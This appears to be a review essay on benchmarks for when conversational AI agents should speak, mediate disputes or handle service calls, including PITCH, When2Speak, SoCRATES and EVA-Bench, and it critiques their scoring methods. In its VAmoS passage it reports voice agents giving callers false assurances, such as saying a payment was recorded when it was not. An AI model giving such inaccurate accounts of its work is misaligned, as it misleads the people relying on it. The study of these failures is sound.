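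An earlier benchmark, *FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows that frequent interruption can be mistaken for alertness. It played emergencies to four systems and measured how often they interrupted. Freeze-Omni interrupted 54% of the time, Moshi 39%, and VITA-1.5 and Gemini never. But Freeze-Omni also took the floor in 94% of ordinary pauses, and its replies often failed to address the emergency. A model judge scored how well each reply recognised the danger, from 0 to 5. Gemini scored highest, with 2.19, while Freeze-Omni scored 1.84 and Moshi 0.81.

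Gemini recognised emergencies best but waited for the user to finish before responding. It would score zero on a test that measured only interruptions, and an evaluator who read only its replies would miss the delay. Unlike the monologues, these scenarios had no neutral version for comparison, so they can't show how much of the interrupting was related to the emergency.

### PITCH: asking the people who were there

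The experiments so far test whether an agent recognises a reason to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the choice between speaking now and later. Its benchmark, PITCH, gives a model a useful message and tests where in a group conversation the model would put it.

The researchers recruited 89 people and held 35 unscripted typed chats in groups of two to four, each lasting 15 to 25 minutes. Some groups discussed a research topic, and others planned something together, such as a three-day trip to an American city. Afterwards, participants reread their own conversation and wrote messages that an AI agent could usefully have contributed. They could use a search tool and an AI writing assistant to do this. One participant wrote a message pointing out cheaper places to eat seafood in Boston. In total, participants wrote 384 messages for the agent.

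For each message, participants chose the turn after which it would best appear (the ideal turn) and an acceptable window, which runs from when the message first becomes relevant to when it is last useful. They could also say that the message should not appear at all. Participants first chose alone, then saw the choices of the others in their group and could revise their own. This produced 1,091 judgments. Before testing the models, the researchers removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have given away the intended place.

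Suppose Maya, Tomas and Ruth had planned their week in a typed chat of 60 turns. They discuss flights early on and come back to the cost of the trip around turn 30. The message is "The ten o'clock flight costs eleven euros more than the six o'clock one." Their judgments, which are invented, might be:

| Person | Ideal turn | Acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 12 | 10 to 18 |
| Tomas | 14 | 12 to 20 |
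| Ruth | 31 | 14 to 35 |

The group has three ideal turns. Any turn from 10 to 35 falls in somebody's window, but only turns 14 to 18 fall in everybody's. If a model put the message after turn 6, it would come too early for all three people. After turn 16, the message would be acceptable to everyone but miss every ideal turn. After turn 31, it would match Ruth's ideal turn but come too late for Maya and Tomas. The study's main measure counts a match with anyone's ideal turn, so turn 31 would count as right and turn 16 as wrong.

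Wang and colleagues tested 28 versions of 15 models, running most models both with and without extended reasoning. In the live condition, a model received the chat one turn at a time and chose after each turn whether to insert the message. Once it chose to insert, it could not reverse the decision. In another condition it also received the next five turns, and in the last it received the whole transcript and picked a turn. A group of lay people who had not taken part in the chats also completed the live condition.

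| | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Most of the live errors came from speaking too early. The models put 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, they spoke about a quarter of the way through the conversation, while participants placed the messages about halfway through. Lay people were also too early in 39.7% of cases, so part of the problem is that the task is difficult.

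The model figures are averages over all 28 versions, which ranged from 6.2% to 32.8% on ideal turns. The best version, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, did clearly better than the lay people. The gap of about five percentage points between lay people and the average model is uncertain, because the margin of error on the lay people's 23.7% would be about five points even with the 331 placements reported in an appendix. The study's main text reports only 192 placements, with the same percentages.

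Many of the models also produced written reasoning, which another language model sorted by type of argument. In 92.8% of the justifications for speaking, the reason given was the message's relevance at that point in the conversation. Only 0.14% included any explicit weighing of whether to wait. This fits the early placements, since a message about flights becomes relevant as soon as someone mentions a flight. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the model to decide whether to insert the message now and didn't mention the value of waiting. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other wordings.

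### Why hindsight raises the score

The same models were three times as likely to find an ideal turn when they could read the whole conversation. The group drifted away from flights at turn 8, argued about hotels and returned to the cost at turn 30. With the whole conversation, a model can compare turn 8 with the later opening, but in the live condition it has to predict at turn 8 whether the subject will come up again.

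A live agent also has many chances to speak too early. Suppose the first acceptable moment comes after 20 turns, and the model has a 3% chance of speaking at each of those turns. It would then speak too early 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20). A model that reads the finished transcript makes only one choice, so its risk of error doesn't accumulate over turns.

Looking five turns ahead raised the score by only 3.4 percentage points. When the live models spoke too early, they did so an average of 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn, so seeing the next five turns would often not have revealed it. A short delay before speaking may therefore help little, even in a chat program that could insert the message earlier in the conversation.

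Testing an agent on finished transcripts could easily mislead developers. In the test, more than nine in ten of its messages would fall in somebody's window, but in use only about half would. Any test that lets a model read beyond the moment of decision has this weakness.

The answer key also reflects hindsight, because the participants chose their ideal turns after the chat was over. If Maya had seemed about to book at turn 6, a sensible agent might have spoken up then, but that would count as wrong if the group happened to change the subject and discuss flights properly later. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts what people will prefer in retrospect, which is harder than making a reasonable decision with the information available at the time, so the lay people are a fairer comparison for live models than the participants are.

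### Disagreement and the answer key

Group members often disagreed about the ideal turn, and all chose the same one for only 30% of the messages. Their ideal turns were within two turns of each other for 54% of the messages, but for a tenth the gap was 19 turns or more. They agreed more about which turns were acceptable, and for 77% of the messages at least one turn fell within everyone's window.

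People agreed on where some messages belonged, such as giving the bus fare right after someone asked what it cost. Other messages fitted in two places. A suggestion about snacks made sense when the group first mentioned food and again when it returned to the subject much later. An answer key with only one correct turn would therefore penalise a reasonable placement.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by accepting any participant's ideal turn, but that makes the test easier where people disagree. If Maya, Tomas and Ruth all choose turn 12, only one turn counts as correct, but if they choose 12, 14 and 31, three do. Larger groups also tend to produce more accepted turns than pairs. And a turn that only Ruth considers ideal scores the same as one that all three do.

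A majority vote would have the opposite problem, because it would discard Ruth's answer whenever she disagreed with the other two. That matters if the aim is an agent that notices quieter people. Reporting all three measures is better than relying on any one of them. The study also reports the share of the group whose windows contain each placement. On average, a participant's own placement fell in the windows of 76% of the other members. Live model placements fell in the windows of 35% of the group.

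Agreement depends partly on the procedure. Participants' placements matched the ideal turns of 31% of the others in their group before they saw each other's choices, and 41% after they had seen and discussed them. The discussion may have helped people notice better places to speak, or they may have moved their choices closer together to be agreeable. Even then, a participant's placement matched the ideal turn of everyone else in the group only 29% of the time, so 100% is not a realistic target for satisfying the whole group.

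### Why accuracy can reward silence

Most moments in a group conversation do not call for an agent to speak, so plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure.

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, built a dataset of about 217,000 decision points from 16,000 artificial group conversations. For each question taken from Yahoo Answers, one language model invented a group that might discuss it and chose a reason for an assistant to join in, such as correcting a fact or supplying data. Another model wrote the conversation, with instructions to have the assistant speak one to three times and otherwise stay silent. At each decision point, the model being tested reads up to eight recent messages and chooses whether to speak. Silence is correct at 87% of the decision points in the test set.

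Nama and colleagues report two error rates. The false intervention rate is the share of moments calling for silence in which the agent speaks. The missed intervention rate is the share of moments calling for speech in which it stays silent. Few moments call for speech, but because each rate has its own denominator, staying silent correctly during the many others doesn't lower the missed intervention rate.

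Out of 100 decision points, 87 call for silence and 13 for speech. The table applies to these points the reported error rates for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, after two kinds of training, and compares the results with those of two programs that need no understanding.

| | False interventions, out of 87 | Missed interventions, out of 13 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 | 13 | 87% |
| Always speaks | 87 | 0 | 13% |
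| Llama, trained on examples | 4 | 7 | 89% |
| Llama, further trained with rewards | 20 | 2 | 78% |

The program that never speaks is 87% accurate but useless, because it misses every opening. The model trained on examples catches almost half of the openings but is only two points more accurate. After further training with rewards for good decisions, the model catches 11 of the 13 openings but also makes 20 unwanted interruptions, so it is less accurate than the silent program. Which version is better depends on the setting. Twenty false alarms might be acceptable in a safety monitor if it catches two-thirds of the hazards it would otherwise have missed, but three friends in a kitchen would probably stop using a device that interrupted them so often.

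During training, two of the smaller models in the study learned to stay silent every time, because silence was nearly always the right answer.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave the same task to other models without training them on it. On a sample of 400 decision points, GPT-4o missed every opening. GPT-5.1 missed 31% of openings and interrupted at 47% of the moments that called for silence. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before deciding, it missed fewer openings, but its interruption rate rose to 73%. The sample can't have contained more than a few dozen openings, so the miss rates are rough.

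Two studies tested an open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same dataset and got nearly opposite results. Nama and colleagues found that it never spoke before training, while Mendi and Bent found that, without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the silent moments. The difference presumably comes from the instructions or settings. Results from only one wording may therefore be unreliable, because they may reflect the wording rather than how well the model judges when to speak.

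A more basic limitation of the dataset is that a language model decided when the imaginary assistant should speak, with no participants to say whether they would have wanted it to. In PITCH, real people judged messages meant for their own conversation. The artificial data are much cheaper and allow training on a much larger scale than 35 chats would, but a high score means that the model has learned when another language model would have its assistant speak, which may or may not suit a group of people.

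### Speech in groups

A voice agent in a kitchen has to work out who is speaking and whether they are talking to it, whereas typed transcripts include the speakers' names.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents in conversations with three synthetic human voices. In some, a speaker asked the agent by name to settle a disagreement, and most agents replied almost every time. In others, the four participants played a word or number game in two teams, each with a leader and a follower. Each follower had to answer the other team's leader. The agent was a follower, so it had to reply when that leader spoke and stay silent after its own leader spoke, although nobody used its name.

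Silence was correct in half of the game trials, so guessing would score 50%. Every agent scored between 46% and 53%. GPT-Realtime got 76% right in a version with only one human player, so the rules were not the main difficulty. A text model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 49% when reading the conversation without speaker labels and 98% with them. The agents seem to have failed mainly because they could not keep track of who was speaking, rather than because of poor judgment about when to speak.

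Using equal numbers of the two kinds of trial keeps an agent from scoring well by always staying silent, but the main results combine both kinds of error in one figure. An agent that always spoke, one that never spoke and one that chose at random would all score about 50%. In their survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) argue that false and missed interventions need separate denominators for this reason.

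Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) do separate them in *Duplex-MPE*. They built 2,000 conversations between three or four synthetic voices and an assistant called Aria. Each contains one request for Aria, and remarks Aria should not answer because they are about Aria, meant for someone else or addressed to nobody in particular. These are some of the results for eight open models when the request used Aria's name.

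| Model | Began a reply within 5 seconds of the request | Stayed silent when it should | Correct, when it spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95% | 93% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex | 76% | 4% | 2% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1% | 82% | 0% |

PersonaPlex was speaking after 99% of the requests, but in many cases it had started before the request was over. Counting only whether each model spoke would rank PersonaPlex above MiniCPM-o, even though PersonaPlex also talked through nearly everything else. Freeze-Omni kept quiet at most of the moments when it should have, but it also stayed quiet when someone asked it for help.

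Each conversation also has a version in which the request does not name Aria, so only the context shows whom it is for. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from a labelled transcript, answered 95% of the requests that named Aria and only 30% of those that did not. The speech models replied about equally often to both. They may have inferred from the context that the request was for them, or the name may have had no effect on their replies. The second explanation is more likely for PersonaPlex because it spoke almost constantly.

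A reason to speak can also disappear while the agent is talking. Ruth might find the ten o'clock flight on her own phone while the agent is announcing it, for example. In some scenes, somebody asks Aria a question and another person answers it three seconds later. When MiniCPM-o was still speaking at that point, it stopped within two seconds and stayed quiet in 56% of cases. FLM-Audio did so in under 1%.

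These group tests measure whether an agent can recognize its turn to speak. In Duplex-MPE somebody always wants Aria's help, and in the MP-Bench game the rules determine whose turn it is. An agent in the kitchen needs to recognize its turn, but these tests don't show whether it would know when to volunteer something.

### What these tests leave out

PITCH comes closest to the decision about the flight, but its chats were typed. People can ignore a badly timed chat message and read it later, but everybody has to listen to a spoken one until it ends, so its length matters as well as its starting point. In *EgoVoice*, 62% of one cascade's interventions that the test had matched to a suitable moment were still playing when the user began the action they described. PITCH counts turns, so it can't detect this kind of lateness. Its median message was 67 words long, which would take close to half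 a minute to say aloud.

As in other replay tests, the people in PITCH can't react to the inserted message, so the study can't show whether the group would have made a better plan or how people would feel about further contributions. Evaluators need live conversations for that, such as the Zoom sessions with planted errors in *Jarvis* (2026).

PITCH also doesn't test very well whether an agent should withhold a message, because participants wrote the messages to be useful and only 4% of the judgments were that one should not appear at all. The groups were small, spoke English and consisted largely of people from American universities who were on fairly equal terms. Views might differ in groups with a clear hierarchy, for example about when an agent should correct a junior employee's boss.

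All of the messages were factual, and so were most of the reasons to speak in the other tests. An agent in a group can also have social reasons to speak. Tomas might be about to embarrass Maya in front of Ruth, Ruth might have been trying to speak for two minutes, or the quarrel might be getting worse. In such situations, the agent should sometimes ask Ruth a question instead of stating a fact, or withhold a fact even though it is accurate. None of these tests has an answer key for embarrassment, exclusion or rising anger.

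*MultiTalk* (2026) comes nearer than the others. It places a model in recordings of real meetings, dinner parties and car journeys as one of the named participants, and its scores include how the model handles disagreement and whether it speaks with awareness of the group. But people can disagree without anger, and a recording may not show that someone feels left out. PITCH asked the participants themselves where a fact belonged. The same method could help here, but nobody asked the quieter members whether they had wanted someone to bring them into the conversation.

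## Simulated disputes and service calls

A replay test can't show whether an agent would calm Maya and Tomas down, because people in a recording can't react to the agent. Nobody can run the real quarrel both with and without the agent, either. Formal disputes are also hard to observe because most mediation is confidential, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They worked from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court, but even these records leave out what people said during the mediation.

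Simulation avoids both problems by having language models play the people. Each model receives private instructions describing what its character wants, how much each issue matters to them and what they will do if the talks fail. The model being tested is the mediator, a third party who helps the others reach an agreement but can't impose one. It sees the background and the conversation but not the private instructions, so it would have to infer that Tomas cares less about the flight than about being consulted. An evaluator can restart the same dispute with another mediator, or with none, as often as the budget allows.

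*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and GPT-4.1 chose when to step in as mediator and what to say. When the parties were told to compete, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with a basic one, and 10.7 with a more active one that looked for specific problems, such as misunderstandings and strong emotions. But when the parties were told to avoid contentious topics, agreement rose by 17.5 points without a mediator and only 13.3 with the more active one. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, mediation can evidently do harm, and an evaluator needs the unmediated runs to detect it.

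### Forty disputes that failed without help

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built a larger and harder test in *SoCRATES*. An AI search agent collected real public disputes in eight domains, including sales, healthcare, law and international relations. GPT-5.4 then turned each dispute into a fictional scenario with up to four issues, each with a fixed set of options. One scenario is based on the closure of a New York hospital. The operator wants to stop losing money, the regulator wants to protect emergency care, and they also disagree about whether the chief executive should apologise in public.

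DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the disputants and wrote a private thought before each message. A conversation ended when everyone agreed, someone walked away, or it reached 100 turns. The researchers ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if none of the runs ended in agreement. They stopped when they had 40 scenarios, five in each domain.

They then changed one condition at a time:

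- **Posture.** The parties compete, avoid the conflict or accommodate each other.
- **Number of parties.** A third disputant joins.
- **History.** The background is five times as long.
- **Emotion.** Both parties are calm, both are volatile, or there is one of each.
- **Culture.** The parties have American, Chinese or Korean profiles, although everyone speaks English.

Including the unaltered version, there are 15 versions of each scenario, which gives 600 conversations for each of the eight mediators. Unlike the models in PITCH, these mediators also had to write what they said.

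After each conversation, another copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 finds the turns that deal with each issue and rates the parties' agreement on it from 1 to 5. An issue keeps its last rating until somebody raises it again. Converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them over the issues gives a consensus score for every turn. Yun and colleagues derive three measures from this score.

Timeliness measures how soon the mediator speaks after consensus falls by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next:

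timeliness = (1 − turns until the mediator speaks ÷ 10) × 100

If consensus drops at turn 12 and the mediator speaks at turn 15, the score is (1 − 3 ÷ 10) × 100, or 70. A mediator that says nothing for ten turns scores 0.

Effectiveness compares consensus just before an intervention with consensus five turns after it, as a share of the room for improvement:

effectiveness = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before) × 100

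If consensus rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.50 × 100, or 10.

Consensus gain applies the same calculation to the final scores of two matched conversations, one with the mediator and one without:

consensus gain = (with − without) ÷ (1 − without) × 100

If the parties end at 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the mediator closes 0.20 of the 0.60 gap and scores 33.

These are the averages for the eight mediators, with the share of turns after which each one spoke.

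| Mediator | Spoke after | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 15% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 32% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
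| Qwen3-30B | 31% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap. Current AI may be able to do better, because the two commercial mediators were small, cheap models. The full GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios but did not mediate them, and stronger models have come out since.

The parties' posture had the largest effect. Compared with the unaltered disputes, competing parties cut consensus gain by 19 to 64 points, depending on the mediator, and accommodating parties cut it by 14 to 67. Qwen3-235B lost the most in both cases. Every mediator did worse when both parties were volatile. Culture had the smallest effect, but scores fell as the profiles moved further from American norms. Adding a third disputant lowered scores much more for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for Gemini and Qwen3-235B, so a good result with two people may not carry over to three.

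The best time to intervene also varied. Intervening early, before positions hardened, helped most when the parties were competing or volatile, but later interventions were most helpful when the dispute involved a third party or a long history, perhaps because there was more to summarise.

The result for accommodating parties is odd, since people who readily give way should be easy to help. The formula may explain part of it, because a small loss lowers the score more when the parties were already close to agreement. If accommodating parties reach 0.90 without help and 0.80 with a mediator, the consensus gain is −100, but the same loss from a starting point of 0.40 gives a gain of only −17.

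The way the researchers chose the scenarios may also exaggerate the mediators' effect. A dispute that settles without help 30% of the time still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row, and so of entering the test. It could then settle by chance when a mediator joins. In the unaltered version, the researchers seem to compare the mediated run with one they kept because it failed, so some of the apparent gain may be luck. A fourth unmediated run of each scenario would show how much.

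### What the measures reward

A mediator that spoke at every opportunity would get an almost perfect timeliness score because it would answer every drop at once. It would score 90 or 100, depending on whether a reply on the next turn counts as a delay of one turn or none. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, which spoke most often, had the best timeliness but the smallest consensus gains.

A mediator that speaks at random can score well on timeliness if it speaks often. If an immediate response counts as no delay, a mediator that spoke at random after 32% of turns, as often as Solar Pro 3, would average about 80, and one that spoke after 15%, as often as Nemotron, would average about 54. Solar Pro 3 beat its random equivalent by about 5 points and Nemotron by about 18, so Nemotron may have been one of the better mediators at noticing trouble despite having the worst timeliness score. Timeliness should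 be reported with a measure of unwanted interventions, just as a missed intervention rate should be reported with a false intervention rate.

Timeliness also doesn't reward preventing a drop, and it can miss a rise in tension. The mediators had instructions to step in when emotions escalated, but the score measures only changes in agreement. Tomas could become much angrier without changing his mind about any flight. Even a change of mind may not count, because in a scenario with four issues, a one-point fall in agreement on one of them lowers the consensus score by about 0.06, which is below the threshold.

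The effectiveness measure has no baseline without a mediator, so a mediator gets credit for progress that the parties would have made anyway. A mediator that speaks often can also get credit several times for the same improvement. Consensus gain is the soundest of the three measures because it compares whole conversations with and without the mediator.

To check the automatic ratings, two people rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. Yun and colleagues call them experts, though they were graduate students working under a researcher with academic training in negotiation. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the students' average, compared with only 0.37 for ProMediate's method, which was applied here by rating every issue at every turn. Part of the improvement may be because the model and the students both kept an issue's last rating until somebody raised it again.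 When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-235B as the judge, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.79 for consensus gain but only 0.41 for timeliness, which is another reason to distrust the timeliness scores.

The 0.82 is good evidence that the model can tell how far the parties agree, but people can agree without becoming less tense. If Tomas says, "Fine, six o'clock, whatever you want," and doesn't speak again all evening, he and Maya agree completely about the flight, but there is probably still tension between them.

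Chen and colleagues found something similar in their simulated civil disputes. When all the parties were told to accommodate each other, they accepted 97% of the settlements and scored 75.5 out of 100 for consensus, but only 53.4 for satisfaction. When they were told to collaborate, consensus was almost the same (76.3) and satisfaction was higher (61.1). This result is partly due to the instructions, which told accommodating parties to put others first, and satisfaction is hard to judge, since even human experts agreed poorly when they rated it. Still, a consensus score alone isn't enough to tell whether a settlement was good or one party simply gave in. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out satisfaction, fairness, trust and emotional repair.

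Good mediation can also reduce agreement for a while. If the agent asks Ruth what she would prefer and she says that she never wanted to go to Portugal, consensus falls, but the group has learned something it needed to know. In ProMediate, a model judge's rating of an intervention had almost no correlation (0.01) with how consensus changed afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject even good suggestions and that skilled mediators bring hidden disagreements into the open. Another possible explanation is that the judge gives high ratings to messages that merely sound skilful. An evaluator can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, and would have to follow the disputes for longer to find out whether the disagreement eventually helped.

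### Grading the message instead of the outcome

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, December 2025) studied online quarrels and mainly graded what the mediator wrote. It used 737 hostile discussions from Reddit. For each one, three language models proposed principles that a good mediator should follow, a fourth merged the lists, and three trained annotators corrected the result. Twelve models then assessed each quarrel and wrote a message meant to calm it, and a small model scored both the assessment and the message against the principles.

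The advantage of this method is that it fits the standard to each dispute, since advice that suits an argument about parenting may be useless in one about football. But the scores differ little between models. On a ten-point scale, the averages ran from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B to 8.41 for two Claude models. GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The judge probably gives nearly every competent message about an eight, though the models may instead be almost equally good mediators.

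Li and colleagues also had a small model write the users' replies to messages from six of the mediators. The choice of mediator affected how toxic the replies were much more than how argumentative they were. Toxicity scores, based on a list of negative words, ranged from 25 to 40, while argumentativeness scores stayed between 6.0 and 6.4. Getting people to disagree without insults may be all a mediator should aim for. The results table has no row for quarrels without a mediator, so it shows which mediators produced calmer replies but not whether any of them helped.

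The models' messages were longer and harder to read than human-written mediation from an earlier dataset, and they contained fewer questions. A message that long, spoken aloud in the kitchen, could annoy Tomas even if every word was considerate.

### Spoken service calls

The dispute simulations are all in writing, but in *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) both sides speak. *EVA-Bench* has 213 scenarios about airline bookings, staff services in healthcare and computer support. A simulated caller with a goal, a personality and a set of rules for making choices talks to the agent over a live audio connection. After each call, automatic checks look for mistakes by the caller, such as drifting from its goal, and any call that fails them is rerun. In a sample of four agents, 12% of calls were rerun. Without the checks, some of the caller's mistakes would have counted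 against the agents.

The turn-taking score comes from timestamps. If the agent interrupts, the score reflects how often it cut in, how long the two voices overlapped and how quickly it recovered. If the caller interrupts, the score reflects how quickly the agent stopped. In other turns, it depends on the response offset, with extra time allowed when the agent has to look something up. To pass on experience, a call needs at least 0.8 for turn-taking and at least 0.5 each for making progress and keeping answers short. A call passes on accuracy if the agent completes the task, keeps to the facts and company policy, and pronounces details such as booking codes correctly.

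Few of the 12 systems did well on both accuracy and experience. The three models that take in and produce speech directly scored 0.82 to 0.83 for turn-taking, while the seven cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. The most accurate cascade, built around GPT-5.4, passed on accuracy in 50% of calls but on experience in fewer than 1%, mainly because it was slow. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best balance, passing on accuracy in 47% of calls and on experience in 57%.

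Each system attempted every scenario five times, which showed how much the outcome of a single call depends on chance. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy at least once in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts averaged 28%. A system that succeeds in four calls out of five has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵). One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform day to day.

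Callers in EVA-Bench can vary in patience, but no score measures whether they become calmer or more upset. The "experience" score covers only features of the agent's speech that probably affect how people feel.

### Angry callers

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) simulated calm and angry customers who phone an electricity company with two to four requests about bills and payments. The angry callers are curt and impatient, and they become more forceful when the agent misunderstands them. Across 14 voice systems, the agents completed 30.4% of the angry calls and 27.8% of the calm ones. The two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't mean that anger helps. The agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a human. Transfers counted as failures because the agent had the means to do every task, although a transfer may be a sensible way to calm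 somebody down.

This study measures whether agents can work with an angry caller, not whether the caller calms down. The simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but in 54% of those the agent had not met all the requirements. An agent can say "your payment is recorded" when no payment has gone through. A score based only on the caller's mood would count that false assurance as successful de-escalation.

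Background voices caused more trouble than anger did. Agents completed 39% of calls when the background was quiet and 9% when a television was on. Some replied to the television or stopped talking because of it. An agent with this weakness would struggle to follow a conversation in a home where other people are talking, let alone calm anyone.

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) tested de-escalation more directly, though in text, in *Controllable User Simulation*. They measured how often users became frustrated with four shopping assistants that differed in manner, and compared two ways of simulating a difficult user. One simulator was trained on past conversations labelled by how they ended, then given the label "ends frustrated". The other started with a personality, such as low patience, and updated the user's mood after each reply. The table also shows how often real users became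 frustrated.

| Shopping assistant | Real users | Simulated, "ends frustrated" | Simulated, low patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13% | 77% | 39% |
| Very brief matchmaker | 12% | 76% | 32% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 9% | 75% | 15% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8% | 78% | 10% |

With the ending fixed in advance, about three-quarters of users became frustrated whatever the assistant did, so the test could not distinguish good assistants from bad ones. The same problem can be harder to notice when a simulator picks each ending in advance at the rates found in past calls. Suppose one reply calms 80% of angry callers and another calms 20%, and a company's old agent used each half the time, so half of the callers in its records calmed down. If the simulator picks endings at that rate, half of its callers will calm down even when a new agent always gives the better reply, although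 the true figure would be 80%.

Results with the simulated low-patience users did differ between the assistants, but these users had a profile in which wordiness and repeated misunderstandings would quickly wear out their patience. The wordy expert's poor result is therefore partly a consequence of that profile. The real users were also an ordinary mixture of people, so the study can't show whether real impatient people would react as the simulated ones did.

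No public benchmark yet seems to score spoken de-escalation itself, whether with angry callers or people in crisis. Crisis calls would also need different measures, because someone in danger may sound calm, and an agent that ends the call quickly and pleasantly could have failed badly.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

All these results depend on whether the simulated people behave like real ones. In the most thorough comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 typed customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and they gave more information at once than real people did. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly change course, while people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated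 customers than with people, and the simulated customers rated it more generously.

Zhou and colleagues combined these differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, times 100. If 20% of people blamed the agent for a mistake and 10% of simulated customers did, the score would be 2 × 10 ÷ 30 × 100, or 67. The index also covers task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. The study's participants were paid volunteers acting out a problem, so customers who had really lost money might differ from the simulators even more.

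Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the same agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so a company that tested only with simulated callers could miss problems that mainly affect those speakers.

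The evidence that simulated disputants are realistic is weaker. Yun and colleagues showed that people could usually tell which of two simulated parties had the more volatile setting (87% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2). This confirms that the setting works, but not that the anger resembles real anger. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare simulated mediations with reconstructions of 20 real disputes by other people with legal training. Most comparisons were ties, but the experts preferred the simulated parties' communication in 50% of disputes and the reconstructed parties' in 5%. They also rated the simulated parties better at avoiding offensive behaviour in 30% of disputes and the reconstructed parties better in 5%. Chen and colleagues count this in the simulation's favour, but it is a drawback for a test of de-escalation because real disputants do offend each other and communicate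 badly.

The bias could also run the other way. A model told to compete may keep competing however skilled the mediator is, when a person would soften after an apology. It is therefore hard to predict how large a consensus gain would be in real disputes. Comparisons between conditions may be more dependable. When Yun and colleagues had Qwen3-235B play the disputants for three of the mediators, the gains changed but the same conditions remained difficult. However, both simulators are language models and may share faults.

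SoCRATES also has the parties speak in a fixed order, so nobody can interrupt or fall silent. In a simulated version of the kitchen, Ruth would get her turn after every round, and the agent would never have to notice that she had stopped talking. ProMediate is more realistic because the next speaker is whoever has the strongest motive to speak, so a party can drop out of the conversation. Neither test includes raised voices or sighs.

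The obvious check is to have people play the same disputes with the same mediators and see whether the mediators rank in the same order, as Zhou and colleagues did for customer service. Neither ProMediate nor SoCRATES has done this. Studies of robots that moderate groups of people use different tasks, so they don't show whether a mediator that does well with simulated disputants would also do well with human disputants such as Maya and Tomas.

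## Live experiments with people

In a live experiment, people talk to an agent and researchers change something about it, such as how quickly it answers. Unlike people in a recording, the participants can react to what the agent does. They can also say whether they felt rapport, which a simulated partner can only imitate. That feeling is hard to measure, though, because people may be polite about an agent they disliked or enjoy one mainly because it is new.

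### Asking people how it felt

The most direct method is a questionnaire. *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for robots. It lists 18 words or short phrases, and people rate how much they agree that each was present in the interaction, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twelve items, such as warmth, empathy and "liking each other", measure connection. The other six, such as focus, smooth flow and equal participation, measure coordination. The rapport score is the mean of the connection average and the coordination average. If Ruth's connection items average 2.5 and her coordination items 4.1, her score is 3.3.

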